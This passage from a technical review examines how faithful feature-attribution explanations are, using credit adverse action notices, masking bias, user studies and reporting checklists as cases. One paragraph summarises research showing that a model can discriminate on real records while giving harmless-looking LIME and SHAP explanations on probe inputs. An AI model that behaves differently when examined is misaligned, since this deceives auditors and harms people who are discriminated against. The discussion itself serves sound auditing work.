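Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because "accurately reflects the model" is an incomplete requirement, not because two of the measures are bad. A list of scores doesn't specify what is being claimed about the model. The person running the test therefore has to choose which altered inputs to use, which responses count in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results, and justify those choices by the setting. The argument is convincing for the two-feature models, where both verdicts are plainly true. It also helps in choosing a measure. Comprehensiveness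 suits someone who wants to know what the output depended on, sufficiency suits someone who wants to know what was enough for it, and infidelity suits someone who will use the sizes of the scores.

### The case of adverse action notices

In the United States, a lender that declines an application must send a letter, called an adverse action notice, that gives the principal reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes an argument from the 1976 legislative history that people benefit from learning, for example, that the problem was a recent change of job. Shanklin and colleagues describe a second aim, which is to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions.

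The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, interprets the rules in its *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored and include every principal one. The lender need not say how a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB doesn't set a fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. It withdrew its circulars on complex algorithms in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that these requirements still stand.

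The foil of such a notice is approval, so in the three-outcome loan example the bank would name missed payments and not account age. But many lenders' models produce only an estimated risk of default, so the comparison has to come from other applicants. The CFPB accepts two methods. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The first comparison fits the foil because it is with people who were approved. The second explains why the applicant scored worse than average, but if an average applicant would also have failed, it doesn't explain why this one failed instead of passing.

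Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for the bank Wells Fargo, where they worked. It has four steps:

1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Subtract the reference's log-odds of default from the applicant's.
3. Divide the difference among the features with SHAP, using the reference as the only baseline, and give closely related features a joint score.
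4. Give the factors with the largest scores as the reasons.

In the example, the lender declines anyone with a predicted risk above 25%. One applicant has a risk of 29.4%, while the reference profile, which takes the 75th-percentile value of every feature, has a risk of 1.6%. The two differ by 3.24 in log-odds, and the scores assign 59% of that difference to the length of the applicant's credit history and 36% to recent credit inquiries. But the applicant is only 0.22 above the cutoff in log-odds. The remaining 93% or so of the difference is between the cutoff and the reference profile, and applicants don't need a risk as low as the reference profile's to get the card.

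The procedure does not require such a distant reference. Shanklin and colleagues argue for one near the cutoff in this setting, because the notice explains why an applicant did not qualify, the CFPB's first method compares applicants with people who barely qualified, and applicants learn more from seeing where they fell short of the actual standard.

This still leaves a choice among near-passing applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated a lender and compared each declined applicant with 50 people who had just passed. When they replaced these 50 with the near-passing people whom the model's decision trees treated most like the applicant, the leading reason changed for 32% of declined applicants. They picked out one pronounced case, an applicant with a seriously overdue account who was using 53% of her credit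 limit:

| | Near-passing applicants in general | Most similar near-passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Average use of credit limit | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of overdue accounts | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of credit card and similar borrowing | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Total difference in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

A factor explains less once everyone in the comparison group shares it, as in Lipton's comparison of Smith with Doe. Errors in the model mattered much less than the choice of group. With the same references, the fitted model and the true risk formula gave the same leading reason for 93% of applicants. The CFPB's wording is closer to the general group, but a lender could defend either group as long as it used the same rule for everyone and recorded that rule.

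The bank's procedure also involves an unstated choice about how to treat joint effects, and it is unclear which choice is right in this setting. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Overdue accounts add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names overdue accounts and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the applicant's record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

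Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. This is the same two-feature conflict, but here it has legal consequences. In the example, the lender could avoid it by naming all four factors, which is no more than the CFPB considers helpful. With more factors, the lender would have to test pairs as well as single factors and explain which rule it used to choose among them.

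### Unnatural inputs

All these tests remove features, which can produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that an image model correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of it, the model changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A comprehensiveness test would treat those irrelevant parts as important evidence.

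They measure this bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masking:

$$\text{Bias} = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of ordinary inputs that the model puts in class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share after random masking. If the model calls half the ordinary scans healthy but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.19. A bias of 0 is reassuring but not conclusive, because errors in opposite directions can leave the shares unchanged.

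Masking can also shift a contrast in one direction. If it pushes every scan towards "healthy", the margin of "tumor" over "healthy" will shrink whichever features the tester removes. Suppose removing the tenth of the features that the explanation ranks highest lowers the margin by 1.4, and removing a random tenth lowers it by 1.0. Only the extra 0.4 is evidence for the explanation. Sufficiency tests are especially prone to this shift because they remove nearly all the features.

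*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of changes to the input, and those changes must be valid for the model. Masking counts as valid only if the model saw masked inputs during training, which rules out most tests on image classifiers trained only on whole images.

Tables of data have the same problem. Credit use is the balance divided by the limit, so changing one of the three figures alone creates a record that no applicant could have. Sudjianto and Burakov always replace all three together. Nair and colleagues also group related features, which can change their total score. For one applicant, two measures of debt scored −0.17 in total when treated separately and −0.33 as a group.

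Unnatural inputs also allow deliberate deception. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues showing that a model can discriminate on real records but behave differently on the artificial records that LIME and Kernel SHAP use, so that both methods produce harmless-looking explanations. An auditor who relied on those explanations could miss the discrimination that adverse action notices are meant to discourage.

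Several remedies exist. A second model can fill the gaps with realistic content, though it may introduce errors of its own. Developers can retrain the model on masked inputs or change its architecture, but this is expensive and impossible for outsiders. Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper method that leaves the model alone and applies a simple correction to its logits:

$$z_{\text{corrected}} = Wz + b$$

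The correction's parameters, $W$ and $b$, are fitted so that predictions for masked inputs match the labels the model gave the complete inputs. With this correction, LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans scored better on sufficiency. However, the correction is fitted to the original label even when the mask covers the tumour, so it could hide some real loss of evidence. Developers who report these scores should also mention that they describe the corrected model.

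### Whether good scores mean useful explanations

An explanation may score well on automatic measures without helping the people who see it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 non-experts to judge whether an image classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. Some of the pictures contained tiny changes designed to fool the classifier.

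| Explanation | Correct judgements, everyday objects and animals | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Map of the pixels that best preserve the class's score | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures of the predicted class | 76.1% | 57.2% |

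Grad-CAM hardly helped, and people did about as well with a map that did not depend on the classifier. In a smaller study with 11 machine-learning experts, those who saw similar pictures were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for those who saw Grad-CAM maps.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether three automatic scores predicted how accurately people judged each picture. All three measure how well a map matches a hand-drawn box around the object. The correlations were at most 0.22, and most were close to zero, so a neat outline of the object is a poor reason to choose a map. The study didn't test sufficiency or comprehensiveness, so it doesn't show whether those scores predict human performance any better. It also left out contrastive maps, which might have been more useful for telling similar breeds apart.

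More recent evidence of this kind is hard to compare. Xuan and colleagues, for example, did not test whether automatic scores predicted people's performance. Sarpong and Commey say that tests with real tasks and expert users are still rare. A developer whose explanations will guide decisions should therefore test them with some of the people who will make those decisions, using cases with known answers.

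### Four checks for a contrast

For an answer to "why P rather than Q?", it makes sense to begin with the cheapest check and continue only once the explanation has passed it:

| Check | Expected result | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the scores (complete methods only) | The margin minus the baseline margin | Too few integration steps, probabilities in place of logits, or lists rescaled before subtraction |
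| Swap fact and foil | Equal scores with opposite signs | Lost signs, a ReLU, a rule that treats positive and negative contributions differently, or different samples |
| Change the foil | A different pattern of scores | A method that barely responds to the class, implausible foils, or features that really do decide both contrasts |
| Remove the top features | A larger fall in the margin than after removing random ones | Unfaithful scores, features that substitute for each other, or unnatural inputs |

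The loan scores for "decline" rather than "refer" pass the first check. If the baseline margin were 0.6 instead of 0, the correct total would be 1.3 instead of 1.9. Sarpong and Commey call this check trivial for methods that are complete by design, and it can only expose mistakes in the calculation. The Wells Fargo scores also add up correctly, despite the distant reference.

Swapping fact and foil tests the method only if the developer runs it again, since multiplying the old scores by −1 would always pass. The earlier relevance rule that assigns relevance only to positive contributions fails this check. It turned two neurons' contributions of 2 and −1 into scores of (1, 0). After the swap, the neurons contribute −2 and 1 to a margin of −1. Only the second contribution is positive, so the rule assigns the whole −1 to the second neuron, giving (0, −1) instead of the correct (−1, 0).

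For the third check, the new foil should be a plausible alternative that differs from the fact in another way. The loan scores pass this check when "approve" replaces "refer" as the foil. If the pattern stays the same, erasing the top feature and measuring both margins can help find the cause. If both margins fall sharply, the feature probably matters for both contrasts. If neither falls, or only one does, the method is suspect, and the randomization tests described earlier can show whether its scores depend on the model at all. This check does not apply to a two-class model, which has no other foil.

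The last check applies comprehensiveness to the margin and compares the result with random removal. The top features are those with the highest positive scores, because removing a feature with a negative score should increase the margin. Removing account age lowers the loan margin by 1.8, while removing one feature at random lowers it by 0.6 on average. For larger inputs, a developer could draw 100 random sets of the same size and count how many lower the margin as much as the top features do. For pictures, the random sets should consist of patches like those in the explanation, since scattered black dots may affect the model differently.

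If removing the top features lowers the margin no more than removing random ones, the next step is to remove groups of related features. If removing a group, such as the savings and the guarantor in the earlier example, lowers the margin sharply, the scores were reasonable and the test was too narrow. If not, repeating the test with other replacement values can show whether unnatural inputs caused the result.

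### What to report with the explanation

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. Its items include the output explained, the baseline, the treatment of missing features, the random seeds and the known weaknesses. They illustrate it with a TreeSHAP explanation of a credit model's default probability, using 1,000 reference records. In their example report, they warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so their individual scores need to be interpreted with care. They also state that there is no sampling error. This is true of the calculation, but another 1,000 reference records would give slightly different scores. The checklist has no separate entry for the foil, which a contrastive explanation needs.

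A record for the loan example might look like this, with invented settings:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fact and foil | "Decline" rather than "refer", because the applicant had expected to talk to a member of staff |
| Output explained | The margin between the two logits, 1.9 |
| Baseline | 100 past applications drawn at random, with an average margin of 0 |
| Method and settings | Exact SHAP for three features, with the same past applications for both classes |
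| Scores and standard deviations over 20 draws | Account age +1.8 (0.13), missed payments +0.2 (0.13), income −0.1 (0.13) |
| Removal test | The margin falls by 1.8 without account age and by 0.6 without a random feature |

The standard deviations show that only the score for account age is clearly different from zero, so the bank shouldn't tell the applicant that her missed payments or income favoured either outcome. She doesn't need the table. The bank could write that the model declined her application instead of referring it mainly because her account was new, and that an older account alone might not have changed the result.
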